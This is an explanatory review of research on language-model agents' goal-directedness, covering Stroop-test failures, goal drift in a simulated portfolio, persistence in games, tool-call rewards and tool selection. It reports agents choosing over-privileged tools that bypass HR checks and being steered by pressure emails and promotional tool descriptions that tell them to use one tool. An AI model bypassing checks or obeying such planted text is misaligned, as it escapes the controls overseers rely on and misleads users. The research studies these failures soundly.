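Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave this task to language models that accept images. The final version appeared in PNAS Nexus in June 2026. Each image contained between one and 40 words. According to a PNAS Nexus press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named the correct ink color for 91% of mismatched words in lists of five, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words and fell to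 24% at 40. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives lower figures for lists of 40, with 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude. The press release also reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025.

Long lists weren't difficult in themselves. The models read the words almost perfectly whatever the ink colour, according to the paper's abstract, which is reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. They also named the ink accurately when it matched the word, but a model can do that just by reading the word. A more useful control replaced the words with strings of Xs, and Dolan reports that the models then named the colours almost perfectly. They could therefore see the ink and keep their place in the list, and failed mainly when there was a colour word to read instead.

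A model can recognise the conflict between a word's meaning and its printed colour and still make errors. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a picture of ten colour words printed in mismatched colours, without any instructions. It recognised the Stroop task but got only seven of the ten colours right.

Patel and colleagues attribute the collapse to the transformer, which has no dedicated mechanism for putting an instruction ahead of a strong habit. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because all the models were transformers and all had far more training in reading words than in naming colours. Patel told Dolan that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, although he considers this different from a general ability to control attention. He also said models that wrote code to analyse the image tended to solve the task perfectly. He regards this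 as avoiding the test, as a person could by blurring her vision. For a software agent that can run code, it is a sensible solution, provided the agent recognises that it needs one.

### Losing a goal during a long task

In a long task, an agent's past actions accumulate in its context and can compete with its goal, much as competing words accumulate in a Stroop list and make it harder. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents keep to their assigned goal under these conditions. They call the gradual departure from it "goal drift".

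Their agent manages a simulated stock portfolio. Its instructions assign it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, and at each step it receives new prices and can buy or sell. Some stocks serve the assigned goal and others serve a competing one, such as profit. The drift score for actions is

drift = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test),

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks serving its assigned goal. An agent that invests 80% of its money this way when left alone and 60% under pressure has a drift of 0.2.

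The pressure consisted mostly of emails and news articles that favoured the competing goal but never told the agent outright to change its goal. Drift across the four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" almost eliminated the drift.

The most effective messages appealed to values from the models' training, for example with the claim that higher profits would help pension funds. The original instruction included no guidance on how to weigh such appeals, so an agent that gave in to them may have been balancing its goal against others rather than forgetting it.

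In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit for a set period as a means to reducing emissions later, then return to low-emission stocks and sell the others. Even when the profit phase lasted 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The models were more likely to keep the old stocks than to buy more of them, although they had instructions to sell them. When the researchers asked the agents at the end what goal they were pursuing, those that had drifted more were more likely to name the competing goal.

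To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions is not the main explanation. They also replaced the agent's earlier replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift scores were higher when the context contained more of these strings, which suggests that agents imitate their own past behaviour.

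The evidence for imitation is weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. Most of the correlations between this test and the original one were not statistically significant. The score also counts uninvested money as drift, and an agent that imitates random strings can't call its trading tools, so a high score could mean that the agent had stopped functioning rather than adopted another goal.

The researchers also had one model continue a portfolio that another had started. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude drifted more when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences weren't statistically significant on their own either, but they fit the idea that reasoning about the final goal during the profit phase leaves a reminder of that goal in the context. All four models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using the test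 to compare newer ones, because the best model's drift score was already close to zero.

### Holding on for too long

An agent that keeps profitable stocks after being told to sell them has lost one goal by persisting with another. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied persistence directly by letting language models choose their own goals.

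In their game, the player chooses which of six potions to make, then selects ingredients in order and learns whether the recipe was right. After 144 free choices, an unannounced test covers all six potions. The researchers ran each model 50 times and compared the results with those of 175 people. One of the models, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments.

| | Chose the same potion as last time | Correct recipes during free choice | Correct recipes in the final test |
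|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept using it. The instructions didn't ask it to learn every recipe, so repeating a success was reasonable if its goal was to fill flasks. This can't explain the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which kept choosing the same potion and failing to make it. In all 50 runs, it chose the first potion on the list most often, although the order of the list had nothing to do with the recipes. The CoinRun agent similarly headed for the right-hand end of the level whether or not that led to success.

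GPT-5 had used minimal reasoning. When asked to reason step by step, it repeated itself slightly more, at 98%. The researchers also let a newer model, GPT-5.4, play through a web page like the one people had used. It tended to repeat the same potions and ingredients whether or not they worked.

For a second experiment, Molinaro and colleagues adapted a game in which players fill fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. Each net can hold only one kind of animal, so switching to a different kind empties it. On every turn, the player is offered some number of each kind. Suppose a net needs 60 animals and already holds 20 crabs. If each turn offers five crabs or 12 fish, finishing with crabs takes eight more turns, but starting again with fish takes only five, so the player should switch despite losing the 20 crabs.

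The researchers estimated how large the advantage of switching had to be before each player was as likely to switch as to stay. This advantage would be 0 for an ideal player, above 0 for one that holds on too long, and below 0 for one that switches too early.

| | Persistence score | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
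| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed animals in only ten of its 40 runs, and only once in each, so the researchers couldn't calculate a score for it. The game shuffled the order of the offers on every turn, so a preference for the first item on the list can't explain why the model switched so rarely.

Different behaviour can produce similar persistence scores. Qwen3 32B's score was close to people's, but the model filled fewer nets, perhaps because it made worse choices when it switched. Gemini 2.5 Pro resembled people on all three measures, though the human data were public and may have been in its training data. GPT-5 persisted longer than people but chose the best alternative about as often when it switched. It could evidently compare the offers at those moments, so an inability to do so probably doesn't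 explain its slowness to switch.

The fishing game is based on human research that links persistence to attention. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 people and tested 26 patients with brain lesions. Participants switched between pursuing goals and doing a separate attention task. Those who persisted more also directed more attention to things related to their goal. While pursuing a goal, people became less sensitive to good alternatives but still responded to changes in the value of the goal they had chosen. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain, gave up goals more readily and did better at the game as a result. The lesion results are good evidence that this region supports commitment, but the link between commitment and attention is mainly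 a correlation between individuals.

Molinaro and colleagues measured the models' choices but not what guided them, so GPT-5 may persist for a different reason than people do. The offers are numbers in its prompt, so an experimenter could easily test this by changing the crab offer in some runs and the fish offer in others while GPT-5 is filling a net with crabs. Each change would need to be large enough to make a different choice best. If GPT-5's attention narrows as people's does, changing the crab offer should affect its choice much more than changing the fish offer.

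## How an agent chooses a tool

When GPT-5 chose between crabs and fish, it was choosing between two ways to fill a net. A software agent choosing a tool also compares ways to reach a goal, but it has to judge each tool by its name, description and output so far.

### A means to an end

The invoice agent queries the ledger only to learn what the company expected to pay. If the same entries were in a spreadsheet, the file reader would work just as well. A maze agent's step to the right is also a means to an end, but the maze agent always has the same few moves. Whoever runs the invoice agent can add a tool, remove it or replace it with another that does the same job.

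An agent that works out what a task requires can find its own substitute when the usual tool is missing. *Flexible Tool Selection through Low-dimensional Attribute Alignment of Vision and Language* (Hao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for choosing physical tools, such as a paintbrush to sweep up coffee grounds when there is no broom. One model estimated 13 attributes of each tool from its picture, including its length and how easy it is to grasp. Another estimated the attributes a task required from a written description. The system then picked the closest match from ten tools, with 74% accuracy, compared with 20% for matching tasks directly to tool names. An agent could compare software tools in a similar way, using what they return and what they change instead of physical attributes.

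An agent must choose whether to call a tool, which one to call, and what arguments (inputs) to give it. Each choice can be wrong independently of the others. The agent might query the ledger for a total that is already in its context, search the web for an entry that only the ledger contains, or query the ledger with the wrong invoice number.

Some training methods score the choice of tool and the choice of arguments separately. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward for small language models that scores tool names and the share of correct arguments. If an email needs an address and a message and the model gets only the address right, it receives half of the argument score. Arguments carry half of the weight because they were slightly harder for the model to learn than names, and the reward shrinks if the model makes more calls than expected.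 The two choices are still connected. When Wu and colleagues steered a model to a different tool, the arguments sometimes changed to suit it.

### What a call is worth

Suppose an agent can answer a question from memory, search the web first, or write and run a program, but can choose only one.

| Option | Chance of being right | Cost | Net value if a right answer is worth 1 | Net value if a right answer is worth 5 |
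|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 3.50 |
| Search | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 4.40 |
| Code | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 4.45 |

The net value of an option is the chance of being right times the value of a right answer, minus the cost. Search is best if a right answer is worth 1, and code is best if it is worth 5, even though the accuracy and cost of each are the same in both cases. Code is right five percentage points more often than search and costs 0.2 more, so it is better than search only if a right answer is worth more than 0.2/0.05 = 4. Search is right 20 percentage points more often than answering from memory and costs 0.1 more, so it is better than memory only if a right answer is worth more than 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

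The choice also depends on how reliable the agent's memory is. If its memory were right 85% of the time and a right answer were worth 1, the agent should answer directly, because that would earn 0.85 on average, compared with 0.80 from searching. An agent that misjudges its own memory will therefore call tools too often or too rarely, even if it knows exactly how good the tools are.

Besides the fee for running the tool, a call adds to the model's later processing. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result stays in the context, and the model processes it again on every later turn. A 500-token result followed by ten more turns adds 5,000 tokens of processing, so the same call adds more processing early in a task than at the end.

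### How agents learn to call tools

Toolformer, a method that Timo Schick and colleagues introduced in 2023, trained a language model to use tools without rewarding it for completing tasks. The model generated tool calls at various points in ordinary text, and a program ran them. The researchers kept a call only if its result reduced the model's loss in predicting the words after it by at least a set margin. They then trained the model on the text with those calls included.

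The prediction loss for a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a sentence says that 40 units at €240 with 20% tax come to €11,520. If the model gives the total a probability of 0.05 by itself and 0.9 after seeing a calculator's result, its loss falls from 3.00 to 0.11. With a margin of 1, the researchers would keep this call. They would discard one that raised the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, because the loss would fall by only 0.12. The margin sets the same minimum reduction in loss for every call, but a lower loss means better prediction of text, which may have little to do with what a user wants.

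Later systems learn from the outcomes of whole tasks. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model first learned tool use from examples and then trained by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a number puzzle. Its average number of working tool calls rose from below one per attempt to about one, and its accuracy improved.

If the reward depends only on the final answer, though, calls are free, and even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies another one. *LightSearcher* (2025) attributes excessive searching in such models to rewards that put accuracy first. The obvious remedy is to charge for each call, but a badly designed charge causes other problems:

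- A flat charge applies equally where the tool is necessary and where it isn't. *Translate-R1* (2026) makes this objection for a model that can call a translation tool, since the model needs help with some languages and not with others.
- Rewarding the shortest successful attempt also rewards lucky guesses. *Translate-R1* therefore charges for calls only after several attempts without the tool have succeeded on the same question.
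- A heavy charge early in training can stop the model from trying tools at all, so it never learns when they help, as *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns.

Rewarding a model for making fewer tool calls doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trains a model to check scientific claims against figures and tables, using an efficiency term from OTC, an earlier method that rewards correct answers more if they take fewer calls. Adding this term cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and raised accuracy by four to five percentage points on two tests. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, while its own method cut calls by 44.4% and improved accuracy on one set of competition problems. The comparison between the two methods is unreliable because OTC's models could make three calls and AdaTIR's only one.

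### A reward with a budget for each task

Ye and colleagues set a separate budget of calls for each training task. They took successful runs from an existing dataset and used a language model to cut each run down to the steps it labeled essential. The number of remaining steps became the budget, and the facts those steps depended on became a checklist of evidence. This budget stayed fixed during training, whereas OTC compares each attempt with the shortest correct one in the current group, so its standard changes as the model does.

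Their reward for an attempt is

R = [c + (1 − c) · b · Cov] × [1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − u))],

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Cov is the share of the checklist that appeared in the tools' results. The factor b gives partial credit for evidence when the answer is wrong. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, γ controls how strongly the cost of calls affects the reward, and u is that cost:

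u = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + (1 − Cov).

A call that repeats an earlier one therefore counts twice, and missing evidence counts as if the agent had spent part of its budget. With a budget of four calls, γ = 1 and b = 0.2, the rewards would be:

| Attempt | u | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, two calls, all the evidence | 0.5 | 1.23 |
| Right, four calls, all the evidence | 1 | 1.00 |
| Right, eight different calls, all the evidence | 2 | 0.62 |
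| Right, no calls | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, four calls, half the evidence | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| Wrong, no calls | 1 | 0 |

Ye and colleagues keep b below 1/3, which guarantees that no wrong answer scores higher than a right one. The fourth row implies that an agent that already knows the answer earns 1.00 by giving it at once, but 1.23 if it first makes two calls that collect the evidence. Here the reward favours checking over answering from memory, whereas the ideal agent would make those calls only if they were likely to improve its answer. This may rarely matter on the training tasks, which all came from runs with at least five calls.

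The training method compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. If no attempt makes any calls, the penalty for calls can't distinguish between them, and the model can get stuck making none. Ye and colleagues therefore added the original successful run to each group. This raises the group's average score, so a wrong answer without any calls scores below average. When they trained a 27-billion-parameter model with their own version of OTC, its calls eventually fell to 0.01 per attempt. With their method, the number stayed well above zero.

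They also put a "low effort" or "high effort" tag in the prompt, with a higher price per call under low effort. The main test was GAIA, a set of questions that can require web searches, files and code. The models were three sizes of Qwen3.5, and the OTC result for the largest comes from before its collapse. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of calls:

| Model | Before this training | OTC | Low effort | High effort |
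|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.27 | 28.1%, 4.14 | 31.9%, 5.01 | 31.9%, 7.60 |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.26 | 40.6%, 5.01 | 39.8%, 3.42 | 43.8%, 4.44 |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.66 | 52.1%, 5.57 | 57.4%, 5.20 | 54.7%, 6.12 |

On four sets of simpler questions that mostly required two facts, the 9B model lost accuracy under both tags. With the low-effort tag, its success rate on one set fell from 75.8% to 63.2%. These questions involved few unnecessary calls, so the training had begun to suppress useful ones.

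On GAIA, 58.5% of the 9B model's reduction in tool calls under low effort came from stopping attempts that would have run to the limit of 20 calls. Almost all such attempts had ended in wrong answers before training. The model also made 57.5% fewer calls on 37 questions that it always answered correctly both before and after training.

The tags seem to work like the costs in the ideal case, since the model makes fewer calls when a tag gives a higher cost. But the model was trained with the same tags and may have learned a separate habit for each. Stating a new cost in words, as in the experiments with failing sources, would better test whether it weighs costs.

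### Unnecessary calls and reasonable bets

Before training their models, Ye and colleagues examined 221 GAIA runs by the 9B and 27B versions. Using a judge model, they found that 82.8% of the runs contained at least one tool call that the agent could have skipped or merged with another, and that 68% of all calls were removable. The two models had similar rates, so the larger one didn't use tools more efficiently.

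These figures probably overstate the waste because the judge knew how each run turned out, and a good decision to gather information can easily produce nothing new. For example, the email thread about the €260 price was worth reading, but there was a 56% chance that it would point to the old price list, which the agent would have named anyway. In that case, a judge looking back might call that step removable.

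Repeating a call with the same arguments and getting the same result is harder to justify. Repetition was among the problems most closely associated with wrong answers. Of the calls that low-effort training removed from the 9B model, the judge labelled 58% as repetition and another 21% as necessary, so the training also removed some useful calls.

### Tools that do the same job

To test how much a tool's function determines an agent's choice, researchers have offered agents tools that do the same thing. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of a tool with identical descriptions. GPT-4.1 correctly used the copy listed first in 80.2% of cases and the copy listed second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second copy.

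They then edited one description and tested both orders, so that position couldn't explain the results. In one edit, they added a sentence with the claim that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and an instruction to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. When they added only that the tool was "actively maintained", GPT-4.1 used it over four times as often as the original, while Qwen2.5-7B used it less than twice as often.

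Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, used real services from an online marketplace. They assembled ten groups of five services that did the same job, such as forecasting the weather, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Each model received every request five times, with a different service at the top of the list each time. The researchers measured bias as the distance from an even split,

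δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|,

where Pᵢ is the share of calls that go to service i and K is the number of services. If an agent gives five services 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 0% of its calls, then δ = ½(0.4 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.4. They calculated δ once for the services and once for the positions in the list, then took the average.

The seven models averaged between 0.25, for the largest Qwen3 model, and 0.38, for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. These averages are high, because even an agent that always called the same service would average only 0.4 (0.8 for services and 0 for positions), as would one that always called whichever service came first. Models with no strong favourite among the services tended to rely more on the order.

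The best predictor of a service's popularity was how closely its description resembled the request. A linear model that combined this similarity with six other features, including the service's age and the number of promotional words, explained less than 40% of the variation in popularity, and only 14% for GPT-4.1 mini. The analysis covered only 50 services, so it could have missed weaker influences. Promotional words showed little effect in this analysis, whereas the sentence Faghih and colleagues added had a very large one. The marketplace descriptions differed in many ways at once, which made them a weaker test of any single phrase.

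Changing the descriptions gave more direct evidence. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services reversed their popularity in one group and barely affected it in another. Scrambling the names alone usually had less effect than scrambling the descriptions. Blankenstein and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one service. The model's use of that service rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, so familiarity can create a preference, although it still usually called other services.

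One proposed remedy for uneven tool use separates finding suitable tools from choosing among them. A smaller model lists the tools that can handle a request, and a program picks one at random. This takes the final choice away from the agent without changing its preferences. In a separate test, 99.6% of the tools the smaller model listed were suitable, but it left out 11% of the suitable ones. The method spread GPT-4.1 mini's calls much more evenly, though one weather service still received too few.

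### Whether these preferences count against goal-directedness

A defender of goal-directedness can correctly reply that when two tools are equally good, choosing either serves the goal equally well. The agent needs some way to break the tie, and always taking the first tool is as good a rule as any. An even split matters for fairness to the companies selling the services, but the user's goals don't require it. The models in Faghih and colleagues' experiment also completed the tasks about as often with promotional text for one tool as without it.

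Responding to advertising is sometimes reasonable. The researchers knew that the two tools were identical, but the agent had only their descriptions. If tools described as effective usually are effective, the description is some evidence that the tool works. If the agent erred, it was by trusting the tool's maker too much, which it could do while still pursuing its goal.

The reply fails if the same cues still decide the choice when one tool is better. Suppose the advertised search tool is right 80% of the time and the plain one 90%, at the same cost, and the agent has seen enough results from both to know this. If a right answer is worth 5, calling the advertised tool yields 0.5 less on average than calling the plain one. An agent that chose by expected outcome would switch to the plain tool, while one that responded only to the advertisement would not. Tests with equivalent tools can't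 distinguish these agents, because both choices have the same expected outcome.

Both kinds of control could also operate in one choice. The invoice agent might decide to search the web because it expects to find a published price list, then pick whichever search tool comes first. The decision to search would be goal-directed, while the choice of search tool would be cue-driven.

### More authority than the task needs

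Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents choose tools with more authority than they need. In each of 544 simulated tasks, the agent had three ordinary tools and three with broader powers, and any of the six could complete the task. One task was to change an employee's manager. An ordinary tool did this through the human-resources system, with its usual checks, while a more powerful one bypassed those checks by writing directly to the employee database.

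The ordinary tools could fail with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks, with Qwen3-8B the highest at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five tasks, but in 13 tasks it chose one after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

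Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It reduced how often one model chose over-privileged tools from 68.8% to 62.5%, but raised another's rate from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training that rewarded finishing tasks with ordinary tools worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little loss of general ability.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested two simpler remedies on the same tasks. They labelled each tool with its level of authority, told the agent to use the least authority necessary, or did both. As a control, they labelled the tools with response times instead. In their version, the first call to every ordinary tool failed and a second call succeeded. The results for their largest Qwen model, Qwen3.5-397B, were:

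| Condition | Powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times shown | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Authority shown | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Authority shown and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Showing the tools' authority halved the rate of over-privileged choices by Yang and colleagues' measure, mostly because the agent tried all three ordinary tools before using a powerful one. It could still have finished the task by retrying any of the ordinary tools. The rates depend on the setup. Llama-3.1-8B made over-privileged choices in 55.9% of tasks in the original study and 12.9% in this one, where after an error it often called tools that didn't exist.

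An agent can choose a powerful tool to finish its task without seeking authority as a subgoal. Suppose finishing is worth 1, a retry works 80% of the time, and the powerful tool always works. An agent that gives no weight to authority should use the powerful tool, since 1 is more than 0.8. If the agent also counts an expected harm of 0.3 from using that much authority, the powerful tool is worth only 0.7, and retrying is better. As with search and code, the choice depends on what the agent values, and an agent may choose the powerful tool because it gives too little weight to the possible harm.

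The agent might also fail to recognise how much authority a tool has, or underestimate the chance that a retry will work. Parkinson and colleagues' results suggest that failing to recognise authority is only part of the problem, because most models eventually turned to powerful tools even when labels described the tools' authority. The instruction had a larger effect than the labels, but it combined a preference for less authority with advice to retry, so its success doesn't show whether the agents had lacked the preference or the advice.

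Results from Claude Sonnet 4.6 provide some evidence that the instruction mattered. Without any help, the model used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of tasks, but it completed 19.9% of all tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. With the instruction, it completed 32.0% of tasks and used powerful tools in 2.0%.

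## Between attending to the right tool and calling it

Most of Parkinson and colleagues' agents eventually used a powerful tool, even though labels described each tool's authority. An agent can therefore have the relevant information in its context and still make a poor choice.

Suppose the invoice agent searches the web for an entry that only the ledger contains. The agent may fail to represent internally that the ledger is the right source, or it may represent this but fail to use it when choosing the call. The accountant sees the same wrong call either way. A clearer description of the ledger tool could correct a failure to represent, but it might not correct a failure to use, which would lie nearer the readout, the late stage of computation that turns what the model represents into an output.

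### Attention weights on the right tool

Chen, whose probe predicted whether a model would pick the right tool, also measured how much attention weight each tool's definition received. The main test used 300 tasks from a public function-calling benchmark and three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Chen started the tool call for the model, calculated the probability the model assigned to each tool's name, and counted the most probable name as the model's choice. The models chose the wrong tool in 198 of the 900 cases.

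Chen then took the attention weights from the last token of the prompt and calculated, for each tool,

m(T) = average over layers and heads of Σ A(k),

where the sum runs over the tokens k in the tool's definition T, and A(k) is the weight on each token. If a definition has three tokens with average weights of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, its total is 0.08.

In 80% of the failures, the right tool's definition had the highest total attention weight, compared with 21% for a random pick. It had a lower total than the wrongly chosen tool's definition in only 10% of the failures. These weights don't fit the explanation that the model overlooked the right tool in a crowded prompt.

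Next, Chen tried to repair the failures, either by editing the prompt or by intervening inside the model. The main intervention adds a constant δ to the raw attention scores of every token in the right definition, before the softmax. If the definition would have received a share w of a head's attention, it now receives

w e^δ / (1 − w + w e^δ).

An attention share of 5% becomes 28% when δ is 2 and more than 99% when δ is 8. Chen used a δ of 8 in every layer and head.

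| Intervention | Failures repaired | Successes broken | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 78.0% |
| List the right tool first | 18.2% | 5.1% | 78.0% |
| Repeat the right definition | 16.7% | 4.1% | 78.4% |
| Raise the output score of the right name | 59.1% | 0% | 91.0% |
| Boost attention to the right definition | 90.9% | 2.7% | 95.9% |
| Steer the hidden state towards the right tool | 90.9% | 1.9% | 96.6% |

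Listing the right tool first repaired 36 choices and spoiled another 36. The interventions inside the model did far better.

To find where the boost works, Chen applied it to a quarter of the layers at a time, using two models and a set of artificial tasks. Boosting only the last quarter raised success from 81.7% to 99.2%, while boosting every layer raised it to 84.2%. Boosting either of the first two quarters made the right choice less likely. Chen concludes that the failures occur at the readout. On this account, the right tool already has a small lead in attention weight, but the late layers don't convert that lead into a choice until the boost enlarges it.

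### Problems with the attention result

Most of the 198 failures depend on how Chen scored the choices. When the same models wrote their calls freely, they named the right tool 92.9% of the time, which leaves about 64 errors in 900. So in at least 134 of the 198 cases, the model would have named the right tool when writing freely. In those cases, we would expect a high weight on the right definition, because the model is about to call that tool.

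The repair is also much weaker when the model writes freely. A boost of 8 cut the share of correct tool names from 92.9% to 20%, perhaps because such a strong boost leaves almost no attention for the user's request. A boost of 2 corrected 67% of the wrong names and broke 4% of the right ones, but accuracy on full calls, which also need the right arguments, fell from 63% to 59%.

Another problem is that the interventions inside the model relied on knowing which tool was right. Boosting a wrong tool's definition makes the model choose that tool instead, and on the artificial tasks a strong boost lowered the right tool's average probability to 0.02. An intervention that can produce any choice will fix failures whatever their cause, including a failure to understand the request. The prompt edits made the right tool more prominent but never told the model to call it, so a fairer comparison would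 add a sentence to the prompt that names the right tool.

Chen also argues for a bottleneck at the readout on the grounds that the attention boost and the hidden-state steering repaired largely the same failures. Of the failures that at least one of them repaired, both repaired 87%. This overlap adds little support, because two unrelated interventions that each repaired 91% of failures would be expected to overlap by about 83%.

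The boosted text includes the tool's name, which the model may copy. Boosting the description without the name still repaired 43.9% of failures, so copying isn't the whole explanation. This boost also broke 38.7% of successes. The measure adds up the attention weights over a whole definition, so a long definition can have a high total just because it has more tokens.

Chen also used the right tool's lead in attention weight to predict which calls would fail. This scored 0.89 on the benchmark, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But it used attention from tokens the model had already generated, including the name of the tool it had picked. Excluding the name tokens barely changed the score. Before the model wrote anything, the score was 0.79, and only 0.60 on a set of artificial tasks. The 80% figure doesn't depend on generated tokens because it comes from the last token of the prompt.

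A method that doesn't use the right answer gives better evidence. When a model's two most probable tools had similar probabilities, Chen picked whichever of its top three had the most attention weight. This raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9% on the same benchmark tasks and from 75.9% to 90.7% on another benchmark. The weights therefore contain information about the right tool that the scored choices didn't reflect. But on simulated airline tasks with several steps, the method lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points. When Chen instead gave the models the method's recommendation as a hint in the prompt and let them write the whole call, accuracy rose by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

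### Changing the choice through hidden states

Wu and colleagues provide independent evidence from hidden states. They steered eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters from one tool toward another, for every ordered pair from a list of 15 tools. The test requests hadn't contributed to the tools' average hidden states. Steering switched the call to the target tool in 56–78% of the 210 pairs, depending on the model. Without steering, the models called that tool in at most 1% of pairs.

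The top figure is close to the maximum possible. Steering at the last layer changes only the first token of the tool's name, and four of the tools' names begin with "get", such as `get_weather` and `get_news`. If the model would have called `get_weather`, steering towards `get_news` produces "get" again, which the model still completes as `get_weather`. This limits the method to 165 of the 210 pairs, and the three best models switched 161 to 163 of them.

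Steering could work just by making the target tool's name more likely, which would tell us little about how the model chooses. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared steering with a vector built from the output weights for the tools' names, which only raises a name's score. This vector worked at least as well as steering at the last layer, but steering switched more calls in the middle layers of all three models tested. When they removed the part of the steering vector that matched the output weights, 92–100% of the switches remained at the layers where steering had its largest advantage, but almost none remained at the last layer. The hidden states therefore carry part of the choice before the model starts to favour a particular name.

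Steering gives only coarse control over which tool a model calls. It never switched a call between tools as similar as `send_email` and `send_message`. On a list of real services grouped by subject, it could move a call from one subject to another, but never between services on the same subject. On a list of only airline tools, however, it switched about half the calls between airline-specific tools in the two models tested, so the vectors can capture more than the topic of the request.

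None of this shows that models often represent the right tool and then call another. If they did, reading the choice from the hidden state should give better results than the model's own calls. Wu and colleagues tested this by picking the tool whose average hidden state was closest to the current one. Models trained to follow instructions named the right tool more often than this method did. On 20 simulated airline tasks, replacing each model's calls with the method's choices changed the success rate by −30 to +5 percentage points across five models.

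The method found the right tool more reliably than some models without instruction training could call it. These models may have represented the right tool but failed to use that information, or their hidden states may have contained only the topic of the request.

Calls were also more likely to be wrong when the hidden state was about equally close to two tools' averages. In four models, the difference in closeness predicted errors with scores of 0.61 to 0.78. At least some wrong calls therefore seem to come from an unclear representation of the right tool, rather than from a clear one that is lost at the readout.

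### Whether a tool is needed

An agent can also go wrong by calling a tool it doesn't need or answering without one it needs. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 15 kinds of single-call task with easy, medium and hard versions. An easy question might ask for 20 + 20 or the capital of France, while a hard one might involve numbers in the trillions or an invented country. They counted a tool as necessary for a model if the model failed the task without it.

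By default, six models made between 2,100 and 4,400 tool calls on 2,250 tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy ones. Yet a probe trained on 900 examples could use a model's hidden states, before the model wrote anything, to predict whether the model needed a tool. The probe scored between 0.89 and 0.96.

Sun and colleagues then used the probe to start each model's answer with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." This cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Telling the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly cut almost as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because the models also skipped calls they needed. Asking them to reason first about whether they needed a tool reduced unnecessary calls in some models but disrupted others. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described the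 call it would make and then failed to produce a valid one.

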